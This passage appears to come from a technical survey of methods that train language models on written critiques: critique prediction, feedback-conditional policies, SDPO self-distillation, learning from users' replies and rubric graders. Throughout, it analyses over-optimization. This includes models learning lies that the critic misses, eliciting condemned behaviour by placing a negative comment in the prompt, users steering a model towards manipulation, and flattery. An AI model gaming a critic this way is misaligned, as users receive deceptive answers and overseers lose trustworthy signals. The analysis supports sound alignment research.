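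Forward prediction can also damage other skills. In *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025), Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to predict GPT-4o's critiques. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, fell from 76.9 to 55.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to the training objective, because the model practises writing critiques when users want answers. Wang, Yue and Chen had seen a small rise on the same test, but their model started at only 27 per cent, so its score had little room to fall. Song and colleagues use critique prediction more sparingly, as an extra loss alongside reinforcement learning.

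### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback*, by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), describes a forerunner of inverse prediction. They took pairs of answers that people had compared and joined each pair into one text, with the worse answer after the word "Bad" and the better one after "Good". They trained the model to predict the answers but not the labels, and ended its prompt with "Good" when they used it. Human evaluators preferred its summaries in 45.3 per cent of comparisons and those of an RLHF-trained model in 30.8 per cent, and the rest were ties.

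Liu and colleagues generated the feedback in Chain of Hindsight from ratings, using templates such as "a good summary", so it was not free text. The extra words in the templates made little difference. When evaluators compared the templated version with one that used only the labels, 74.3 per cent of their judgments were ties.

Luo and colleagues extended the idea to free-text critiques and worked out what a model trained this way should learn. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model, or reference policy, writes answer $y$, and let $p(c \mid x, y)$ be the probability that the critic responds with critique $c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer once the critique is known:

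$$\pi(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y')}$$

A model that follows this rule is a feedback-conditional policy. It favours answers that the original model was likely to write and that the critic was likely to describe in those words. The message to the brother, with invented figures, shows how this works.

| Message | Usual probability | Chance that the critic writes "Kind and honest" | Probability when the prompt requests that comment |
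|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with the repair bill | 60% | 1% | 7% |
| Warm, with "Money is tight" | 20% | 20% | 43% |
| Honest but curt | 15% | 4% | 7% |
| Honest and warm | 5% | 80% | 43% |

Requesting the comment nearly eliminates the lie about a repair bill and makes the honest, warm message almost nine times as likely. But it also doubles the probability of the vaguer lie. The policy learns which messages get the comment, and that lie sometimes gets it because the critic fails to detect it.

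Ordinary fine-tuning is enough to learn these probabilities. Suppose the reference policy writes 1,000 messages in the usual proportions and the critic comments on all of them. The critic writes "Kind and honest" 92 times: 6 times about the repair bill, 40 about "Money is tight", 6 about the curt message and 40 about the honest, warm one. Those 92 messages have exactly the proportions in the last column. Training therefore only has to raise the probability of each message given the comment it actually received, which means maximizing

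$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}},\; c \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y)} \big[\log \pi(y \mid x, c)\big]$$

Nobody has to calculate $p(c \mid x, y)$, which would be impossible for a human critic, or sort the critiques into good and bad.

Real critics rarely repeat themselves word for word, and entirely favourable comments may be scarce. Luo and colleagues expect the model's knowledge of language to make up for this. They compare the model to an image generator that can draw a surfing banana after seeing bananas and surfers only in separate pictures. A model that has seen "Kind, but it gets there by a lie" and "Honest, but it will hurt him" might work out what "Kind and honest" requires. They did not test this kind of recombination on its own.

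### The online stage

So far the policy has learned only from the reference policy's answers, few of which may be good. Luo and colleagues therefore add an online stage, in which the policy learns from its own attempts to earn praise:

1. They draw a favourable comment from a pool and place it before the prompt, between two special markers.
2. The policy writes several answers.
3. The critic comments afresh on each answer.
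4. They fine-tune the policy to produce each answer given its fresh critique.

Step 4 uses the comment that the answer received, which may not be the one requested. If the policy is asked for a "Kind and honest" answer but writes the lie about the repair bill, the critic points out the lie in its new comment, so the model doesn't learn to associate that message with praise. When the trained model is used, a favourable comment again goes before the prompt. Luo and colleagues drew one at random for each question in their tests.

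The formula also shows what repeated rounds do. If the requested comment $c^+$ never changed and the policy fitted its data perfectly, then after $T$ online rounds

$$\pi_T(y \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, y)^{T+1}$$

One round would raise the honest, warm message from 43 to 79 per cent and lower "Money is tight" to 20 per cent, because the critic praises the honest message four times as often. But if the critic could not tell the two apart, "Money is tight" would keep its original lead of four to one, no matter how many rounds followed.

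Luo and colleagues present their method as an alternative to maximizing a reward, and it avoids turning critiques into numbers. But they prove that the feedback-conditional policy is the optimal solution to a familiar reinforcement learning problem, with the reward $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers who condition the model on praise are still training it towards what the critic praises, so they should expect over-optimization if the critic is easy to fool.

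### Results in mathematics

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, with OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano as the critic, which also scored each answer from 0 to 10. They used these scores to train a competing model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that favours answers scoring above the average for the same problem. They also did separate runs on general reasoning.

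| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics (five tests) | General reasoning (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy with online stage | 38.7% | 47.8% |
| Critique fine-tuning on the same kind of critiques | 9.1% | – |

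In mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the online stage. The 0.3-point lead over GRPO is too small to mean much, but even a tie is impressive because scalar rewards suit mathematics unusually well. Late in training, GPT-5-nano gave GRPO's answers higher scores although they were no more accurate, so some of the extra score must have been for something other than correctness, which is a mild form of over-optimization.

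The experiment was a poor test of what detailed critiques can do. GPT-5-nano was given the correct final answer and told not to mention where a solution went wrong. A typical comment was "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound", which conveys little more than a grade. The method also relied on numerical scores and filtering. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the favourable comments for the pool, and they discarded problems on which the model's eight attempts were all right or all wrong.

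Critique fine-tuning probably did so badly because the comments had so little detail. GPT-4o's critiques had checked the reasoning, so a model that learned to write them also practised reasoning, but a model that learns to write "Correct and clear" practises almost nothing useful. Inverse prediction works better with such comments because the model always learns to write a full solution.

Luo and colleagues also tried comments in the style of ordinary users, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." Training on these gave 32.8 per cent, compared with 35.3 per cent for reviewer-style comments in an otherwise identical run. (Both runs updated the policy once per batch of answers, whereas the run that reached 38.7 per cent made four updates per batch.) The loss of 2.5 points is worth accepting if casual comments are much easier to collect. However, GPT-5-nano wrote the casual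 comments too, with the correct answer in its prompt, and real users often misjudge whether a solution is right.

### Whether the model understands the comment

If the policy has learned what comments mean, changing the comment should change its answers to match. Luo and colleagues tested this with four comments, using the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. The model scored 63.8 per cent on these problems before training.

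| Comment placed in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 |
| Incoherent, incomplete and unfocused | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 |

The policy clearly responds to the comment. This comes from the training, since Qwen's own instruction-following model scored 76 to 78 per cent whichever comment it was told to expect. The changes roughly match the comments, with longer answers for "verbose" and more code for "superfluous code".

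Most of the table would also fit a simpler explanation, that the policy may have learned mainly to tell praise from blame and to write worse answers the more blame a comment contains. The last comment calls the solution correct, yet accuracy with it was almost 10 points below the untrained model's. Code also became more common with the two other critical comments, though neither mentions code. A stricter test would use comments that are equally critical but about different faults. For example, the policy should write a kind but dishonest answer when given "Kind, but it gets there by a lie", and an honest but hurtful one when given "Honest, but it will hurt him".

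Kapusuzoglu and colleagues used a related method and offer better evidence that the content of critiques matters. Their model takes a prompt, its own first answer and a critique, and learns to reproduce a correction written by a stronger model. They trained three versions that differed only in the critiques. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the version with relevant critiques scored 31.7 per cent, the version with one generic sentence in place of every critique scored 26.7, and the version with critiques of unrelated problems scored 18.3. The order was the same on two other tests, though the gaps were smaller. If the model had ignored the critiques' content, the three versions should have scored about equally well.

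### Praise for concision and shrinking answers

Some of the favourable comments in Luo and colleagues' pool praised concision, and these made the online stage unstable. When the policy was asked for a concise solution, it wrote a shorter one. The critic called it concise, so training strengthened the link between that comment and short answers, and the next round's answers were shorter still. After Luo and colleagues removed comments about length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, which probably suits mathematics, where a model often needs to write out many steps.

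The formula for repeated rounds predicts this. If shorter answers are more likely to earn the word "concise", every round favours them again, and the comment sets no lower limit on length. Training on other kinds of praise could also go too far. A policy repeatedly trained towards "kind" might end up writing the brother a message full of flattery, unless the critic starts to object.

### Condemned behaviour on request

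Inverse prediction trains a model on its bad answers as well as its good ones. In the example of the message to the brother, it makes the model more likely to write the lie when the prompt contains the comment about it. A swindler might exploit this by putting "Warm, plausible and entirely false" in the prompt, though for developers conditioning on negative feedback is "rarely useful", as Luo and colleagues remark.

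The model could already produce bad answers before this training, since the reference policy wrote every criticized answer in the offline data. Training adds an effective way to elicit them. With the most critical comment in the prompt, the trained model's accuracy was 47 points lower than the untrained model's. If the policy can combine good qualities that it has only seen separately, it can presumably combine faults too.

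Developers who run the model on their own servers can add the praise themselves and strip the special markers from users' messages. They lose this protection if they release the model for download. Even on their own servers, it may be incomplete, because a model that has learned to match its answers to comments might also do so in ordinary conversation. A user who complains "You keep lying to me" could then get more lies. Luo and colleagues did not test for this, but Tayal and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that models trained with critiques in view may learn to follow even incorrect ones.

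Good behaviour also comes to depend on a favourable comment in the prompt. Luo and colleagues put one before every test question and leave training the model on prompts with no comment to future work. Without the comment, a model taught honesty this way might go back to writing the whole range of messages in its training data, including the lies.

Developers could reduce these risks by leaving the worst answers out of the training data. In the offline stage this might not hurt performance much, since a model trained to imitate only correct answers scored 30.4 per cent in mathematics, while the feedback-conditional policy, which also learned from wrong answers, scored 28.8 per cent. Messages to a brother have no answer key, but developers could use the critiques to filter out those that contain a lie, at least where the critic noticed it.

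## Training the first answer to match the answer given after criticism

If a critic tells a model that its message to the brother "gets there by a lie", the model will probably write an honest one. But if the woman makes the same request in a new conversation, the model is likely to repeat the lie about the repair bill. The critique was only in the text of the earlier conversation and did not change the model's parameters, so the improvement ended with that conversation.

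Rewarding a model for good second answers does not reliably improve its first answers. Song and colleagues tried this on Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which the solver has to work out which characters always lie. The model answered, read a critique and answered again, earning a reward for each correct answer. Afterwards its first answers were right 35.2 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for a model trained without critiques. A model can earn the second reward by getting better at following critiques, which does not help a user who only wants one good answer.

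Self-distillation trains the first answer directly. Developers run the same model with and without the critique in its prompt, and train it to behave without the critique as it does with it. They call the model the teacher when it sees the critique and the student when it doesn't. ILF, an earlier and simpler method, fine-tunes the model on one chosen rewrite of each answer.

### Scoring each word of the first answer

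*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which doesn't need a rewrite at all. One round goes like this:

1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A critic comments on the answer, or a computer returns an error message.
3. The model reads the prompt again with the comment added. It writes nothing new, but calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its first answer.
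4. Training makes a token more likely if the comment raised its probability, and less likely if the comment lowered it.

For token $y_i$ in an answer to prompt $x$, with critique $c$, the training signal is

$$A_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x, c, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before that token. Take the message "I wish I could help, but a repair bill has emptied my savings" and the critique "Kind, but it gets there by a lie". The probabilities below are invented.

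| Word | Probability without the critique | Probability with the critique | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "help" | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.1 |
| "repair" | 0.30 | 0.06 | −1.6 |
| "bill" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The signal is strongly negative at "repair", where the lie begins. "Bill" is part of the same lie but gets no signal, because it is the obvious next word after "repair" with or without the critique. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same signal, so a low score for this message would discourage "I wish I could help" as much as the excuse.

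The full version of SDPO compares all the tokens that the model could have written at each point. It minimizes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<i})\big)$$

Matching next-word probabilities lets the model learn from words it never wrote. After "but a", seeing the critique might raise the model's probability of "loan" from 0.02 to 0.20, since the message could honestly continue "but a loan isn't something I can offer". Training then makes "loan" more likely when the model hasn't seen the critique. Developers hold the probabilities of the teacher, the model that sees the critique, fixed during each update because training could otherwise also close the gap by teaching the model to ignore the critique.

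In one demonstration, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The tokens whose probability fell were concentrated at the mistake, though the feedback did not give its location or include corrected code. SDPO also takes little more time to run than GRPO, because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one.

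On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 48.8 per cent with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with GRPO. The feedback consisted of error messages and failed tests. Larger models gained more. Two later findings make this lead less impressive. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training and evaluation used the same 131 problems, although the evaluation added hidden tests. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with the same model and reported 47.3 per cent for SDPO and 45.6 per cent for GRPO. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from how the researchers set up and tuned each method.

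### Learning from what users say next

Programming mistakes often produce error messages, but moral mistakes, such as lying to a brother, don't. The nearest equivalent is the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applies SDPO to ordinary conversations by adding that message to the teacher's prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide. When a user asked for an email in a more formal tone, the probabilities of "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" fell sharply. When a user changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, hardly any probabilities changed. Developers may therefore not have to separate feedback from other messages before training.

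The researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations, which contained about 50,000 answers, each followed by a user's reply. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Test | Qwen3-8B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
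| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one improved far more on AlpacaEval but got worse at mathematics and coding, perhaps because it interpreted the replies less reliably. Two models from another family, Olmo3, improved slightly on most tests.

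The models did not improve by copying the logged answers, which older OpenAI models had written. Users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

The choice of conversations also affected the results. The 14,000 conversations came from about 3 per cent of a larger set, selected for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for changes. When trained on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from the larger set, Qwen3-8B reached only 50.7 on AlpacaEval, and its score in mathematics and coding fell slightly.

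These are modest gains on tests of general usefulness, and another model judges the answers in AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Training on users' replies made Qwen3-8B somewhat better at doing what people ask, but there is no sign that it made the model more truthful. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, it scored 36.6 per cent before training and 36.5 after.

### The user's hidden reward

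Kleine Buening and colleagues also ask what this training maximizes. They suppose that the user has a hidden reward $r(x, y)$, the value she places on answer $y$, which she never states as a number. They then make two main assumptions. One is that she tends to send the message $o$ that benefits her most:

$$p(o \mid x, y) = \frac{e^{r(x, y, o)}\; p(o \mid x)}{Z(x, y)}$$

Here $r(x, y, o)$ is the reward when she follows the answer with that message, and $r(x, y)$ is its average over the messages she might send. Dividing by $Z(x, y)$ makes the probabilities of her possible messages add up to one. The other assumption is that the model, on seeing her message, behaves as if it had applied Bayes' rule:

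$$\pi(y \mid x, o) \propto \pi(y \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, y)$$

Together these give the average training signal for a whole answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = r(x, y) - \log Z(x, y)$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues read the equation as showing that SDPO implicitly maximizes the user's reward, and they stress that the assumptions are idealized.

The equation is weaker than it looks because $Z$ also depends on the answer. If an honest message is worth two more points to the woman no matter what she types next, those two points appear in both terms on the right and cancel out.

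The Bayes assumption also fits complaints badly. A model that followed it would act like a feedback-conditional policy, so the comment "it gets there by a lie" would make lies more likely. SDPO can learn from complaints only because real models treat them as requests to do better. The derivation therefore doesn't explain why the method works on complaints, which are the replies that matter most for correcting a model.

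### Adapting to one person

Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether SDPO adapts to different tastes, as it should if it tracks what a user wants. Qwen3-4B summarized Reddit posts for a user, played by Qwen3-8B, who liked concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent after 200. The trained model did at least as well as the original did when its prompt described the user's tastes. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

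A second experiment introduced three preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. The user first disliked emojis, then also filler and empty praise, and finally also long lists and heavy formatting. The model kept following the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones.

The conditions were ideal for learning, since the simulated user commented on every answer, briefly and only about the preference in question. Qwen3-8B wrote these comments and also judged the summaries, with instructions to consider style and ignore factual accuracy. A preference for short summaries applies to every summary, but a commitment to honesty shows only when a lie would be convenient, so 50 interactions might contain few chances to learn it.

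Fast adaptation is also a risk. Suppose the woman likes the repair bill and replies, "Perfect, he'll never check." With that reply in the teacher's prompt, the excuse becomes more likely, so SDPO reinforces it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, so users could steer a model towards misleading or manipulative behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt to guide how it interprets replies, but did not test this.

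### Learning from the revised answer

Song and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Text Feedback. Its self-distillation method, unlike SDPO, has the model write the better answer. The policy gives a first answer, reads a critique and writes a revision $y_1$, which receives a reward $R$. Training then adjusts the probability of writing that revision in response to the original prompt alone. The update is

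$$\big(R(x, y_1) - b\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that makes the revision more likely. Training makes revisions that score above the baseline $b$ more likely and those that score below it less likely, whereas ILF does not train on the refinements it rejects.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. GRPO would normally use the average reward of the group, here the revisions of several first answers to one prompt. If all the revisions succeed, each scores exactly the average and the update is zero. With $N$ revisions that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that all succeed or all fail is

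$$p^N + (1 - p)^N$$

If each of eight revisions independently has a 95 per cent chance of success, all eight succeed in about 66 per cent of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. At a 99 per cent success rate, the share rises to 92 per cent, so the first answer improves less as the critiques become more reliable.

Song and colleagues instead set $b$ to the average reward of the first answers, so the signal shrinks only when those answers are already good. Suppose two of the model's eight messages to the brother are honest at first, and all eight are honest after criticism. The first answers average 0.25, so each revision gets a signal of +0.75 instead of zero.

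The method allows some bias to keep training stable. An exact update would weight each revision by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with the critique. This ratio can become extreme in a long answer. If each of 200 tokens is 2 per cent less likely without the critique, the weight for the whole answer is about 0.02. In the experiments, training with these weights was unstable even when the researchers capped them, so the final method leaves them out. ILF makes a similar simplification by treating every refinement as equally probable.

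### Predicting the critique as a second task

The other method from Song and colleagues keeps ordinary rewards for both answers and adds the task of predicting the critique. The policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over both answers and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the prediction task. This helps most when success is rare. If one answer in a hundred is right, a model that learns only from rewards needs on the order of a hundred attempts to get a usable signal, while every failed attempt comes with a critique to predict. After training, the model can also criticize its own answers and revise them, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

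Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with both methods, and a much larger Qwen model wrote the critiques. The table gives scores for first answers, which the model wrote without seeing a critique.

| Task | Before training | Rewards alone | Rewards for both answers | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (0 to 1) | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
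| Binary Matrix puzzles (0 to 1) | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 (0 to 1) | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench stories (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (1 to 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat rewards alone on all five tasks, and the gains were largest where the test closely resembled the training. In mathematics, the gains were only 2 to 4 points. The models in the WritingBench row had trained only on stories, while the test covers many other kinds of writing. Self-distillation's lead over rewards alone was 1.97 points on stories but 0.79 on WritingBench, so less than half of the gain carried over. Models judged the writing in both cases. Rewarding second answers usually does little to improve first answers, but the Binary Matrix row is an exception.

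Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves puzzles and on mathematics, which is good evidence that the model learned from what the critiques said and not just from having a second try. They also tested imitating only the correct revisions, which is close to ILF, and this did worse than their method.

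### Critiques that follow the answer step by step

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) found that giving the teacher a step-by-step critique worked better than giving it a correct solution. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics in three ways: GRPO with rewards alone, self-distillation with a reference solution in the teacher's prompt, and self-distillation with a critique in the prompt instead.

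| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8% | 56.7% |

The test had only 30 problems, and each figure is the method's best result at any point in training. The 5-point lead in average accuracy over the reference solution equals fewer than two problems, so it could easily be chance.

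The token-level signals plausibly explain the lead, though. A reference solution uses its own steps and notation. When the model sees that solution, it assigns lower probability to almost every token of its own attempt, even when the attempt is correct. Training then penalizes harmless differences of style along with errors.

The step-by-step critique avoids this by copying the model's correct steps word for word, replacing the first wrong step and continuing from there. Models tend to repeat text that is already in their prompt, so the copied steps become more likely and the wrong step, which the critique leaves out, becomes less likely. Two variations failed because the model tended to repeat an error when the critique quoted it before correcting it, and a correct step became less likely when the critique called it correct without copying it.

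For the message to the brother, this suggests quoting "I wish I could help", leaving out the repair bill and writing an honest continuation. The critique "Kind, but it gets there by a lie" does none of this. Praising the message's kindness may not be enough to preserve its kind words. But a critic who follows the advice writes most of a new message, which takes nearly as much work as writing a demonstration. In the experiment, a much larger model wrote the critiques with access to the reference solution.

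### Critiques of social behaviour

Most of this research uses tasks with a correct answer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closer to values in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* by training a model to simulate people. The ten tasks include predicting a fictional character's choices, writing as a chatbot user would, and Sotopia, in which two characters with private goals negotiate. After each first answer, a judge model writes a critique and the model being trained writes a revision. The method, DITTO, puts first answers and revisions into one group and trains on both with GRPO, which compares each answer with the group average, so a good revision counts as above average.

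DITTO averaged 0.726 over the ten tasks, compared with 0.678 for GRPO without critiques. Sun and colleagues report larger gains on subjective tasks, but the pattern is uneven. Scores on a classic test of reasoning about false beliefs rose by 11 points, as much as on the test of characters' choices, while scores on literary role play fell. Most tasks had 100 test cases, so some of these differences may be noise. The same small model judged Sotopia during training and in the final test, so higher scores there may partly reflect training to suit that judge.

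The most relevant result for values is that DITTO preserved characters' ability to keep secrets better than GRPO, under which it deteriorated as training went on. Sotopia's judge scores several aspects of a conversation, including whether a character reveals private information. GRPO combines these scores into one number, so a good deal can make up for a revealed secret. A written critique can identify the revealed secret even when the negotiation went well.

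SDPO collapsed on most Sotopia measures other than secret-keeping. Adding GRPO helped, but the combination still did worse than DITTO. Developers who want to train on critiques of social behaviour therefore have some reason to prefer methods that write and score a revision.

### Teachers that cannot use the critique

Self-distillation can pass on an improvement only if the critique changes what the model writes. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, found that even the leading models of 2025 often failed to use feedback on hard problems. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash received precise corrections to its mathematics and repeated its wrong answer twice.

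Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini to use feedback by rewarding it for solving mathematics problems over several rounds of hints. The hints came from a model that knew the answer but almost never revealed it. The skill transferred to other subjects, and accuracy on linguistic puzzles with hints rose from 42 to 56 per cent. They also note that a model trained to accept corrections might become more inclined to flatter.

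Li and colleagues build this kind of training into self-distillation. In SDPO the teacher never gets any practice at reading critiques, and as the student improves, the critique makes less and less difference. Their method, Variational Policy Distillation, trains the teacher on the quantity

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

which is SDPO's signal added up over the whole answer and multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Training pushes it up for correct answers and down for incorrect ones, so the teacher gets better at telling them apart. The student then learns from the improved teacher, with about five student updates for each teacher update.

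On science questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 77.2 per cent with this method, 74.4 with SDPO and 73.1 with GRPO. When the model wrote its own critiques, this method scored 78.1 and SDPO 74.9. The extra training added 30 to 55 per cent to the running time. The method also requires a reliable way to mark answers as correct or incorrect. If a developer's marking system wrongly accepts "Money is tight" as honest, the teacher will learn to accept it too.

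SDPO's performance fell almost to zero with models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, probably because these models couldn't interpret the feedback. Variational Policy Distillation delayed the collapse but still did worse than GRPO. GRPO also remained the best method in mathematics.

### Teachers that know too much

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation for the trouble with mathematics. They gave a reasoning model 100 problems that it usually got wrong, varied how much help it got, and counted words expressing doubt, such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe".

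| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see a full solution can answer without expressing doubt or checking its work. A student model trained on such answers learns to write with the same confidence, even though it can't see the solution. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 800 correct answers that it had written with full solutions in view, and its score on the AIME24 competition problems fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent. When they instead used 800 correct answers that the model had written without help, it scored 51.0 per cent. All the training answers were correct, so the damage must have come from how the model wrote them.

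SDPO had a similar effect. With full solutions in the teacher's prompt, the AIME24 score fell by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. The score fell less when the solutions omitted their reasoning. To test whether the missing doubt caused the decline, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express doubt. Answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. In an earlier study by the same team, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), two models trained on their own correct reasoning with the doubt removed also did worse on AIME24. Their scores fell from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and from 16.7 to 3.3 per cent, although the test has only 30 problems, so these are losses of two and four problems.

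Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO succeeds in chemistry because the questions come in only six main types. A model that has practised a type of question can safely skip expressing doubt. When they trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO learned those problems faster than GRPO, but with 512 it fell behind. Its results on unfamiliar problems were worse than the original model's at every training set size. Values are probably more like mathematics than chemistry, since honesty matters in many types of message and few critics will comment on every type.

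Most critiques reveal much less than a full solution, which should make them safer, but they can still contain facts that the model won't have when it is in use. Suppose the critic adds, "Tell him the real reason, that you never lend money to family." The model can use this critique to write an honest message, but it won't have the next woman's reason for refusing her brother. If training teaches it to say that she never lends to family, it will be inventing an excuse again.

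## Turning critiques into an automatic grader

The methods described so far need roughly one critique for every answer the policy learns from. Reinforcement learning can use a hundred thousand answers, and few critics will read that many. Developers can instead infer what the critic values from a smaller number of critiques and build a grader that scores new answers by those values. If there are only a few hundred answers to correct, rewriting each one is simpler and probably safer.

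As with any proxy, the risk is over-optimization. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a grader's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$J(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + B(y) + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ is the grader's bias and $\epsilon$ is random error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many answers, so the harm comes from the bias.

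### Inferring what the critic values

The most explicit way to build a grader is to list the features that might matter and estimate how much weight the critic gives each one. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, did this for a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what each shape was worth, and after each round she could send the learner any message she liked. Sumers and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback:

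- Evaluative feedback, such as "Good job", is about everything the learner just did.
- Imperative feedback, such as "Top left would have been better", points to something else the learner should have done.
- Descriptive feedback, such as "I think Yellow is bad", names a feature directly.

Their model turns each comment into a sentiment $\zeta$, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list $f$ of the features the comment is about. It then assumes that

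$$\zeta = f \cdot w + \text{noise}$$

and uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the teacher's weights $w$.

The same calculation works for the critique "Kind, but it gets there by a lie". Suppose a message scores +1 or −1 for honesty and +1 or −1 for kindness. The model starts out with no idea whether the critic cares about either, so each weight has a mean of 0, with a variance of 4. The noise has a variance of 1. Sumers and colleagues split comments at punctuation, which here gives "Kind" and "but it gets there by a lie". Say the first has a sentiment of +1 and the second −3. When a comment is about one feature, the new mean of that feature's weight is

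$$\frac{4}{4 + 1} \times \frac{\zeta}{f}$$

The weight on kindness becomes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The message's honesty was −1, so the weight on honesty becomes 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The variance of each weight falls from 4 to 0.8.

Now suppose the critic had given only a thumbs-down worth −2, the sum of the two sentiments. This applies to the whole message, which was kind and dishonest, so it could mean that she values honesty or that she dislikes kindness. The update treats these as equally likely and gives weights of 0.89 for honesty and −0.89 for kindness. The two graders would score new messages like this:

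| Message | Score after the thumbs-down | Score after the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and warm | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Honest but curt | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Warm, with an invented excuse | −1.8 | −1.6 |
| Curt, with an invented excuse | 0.0 | −3.2 |

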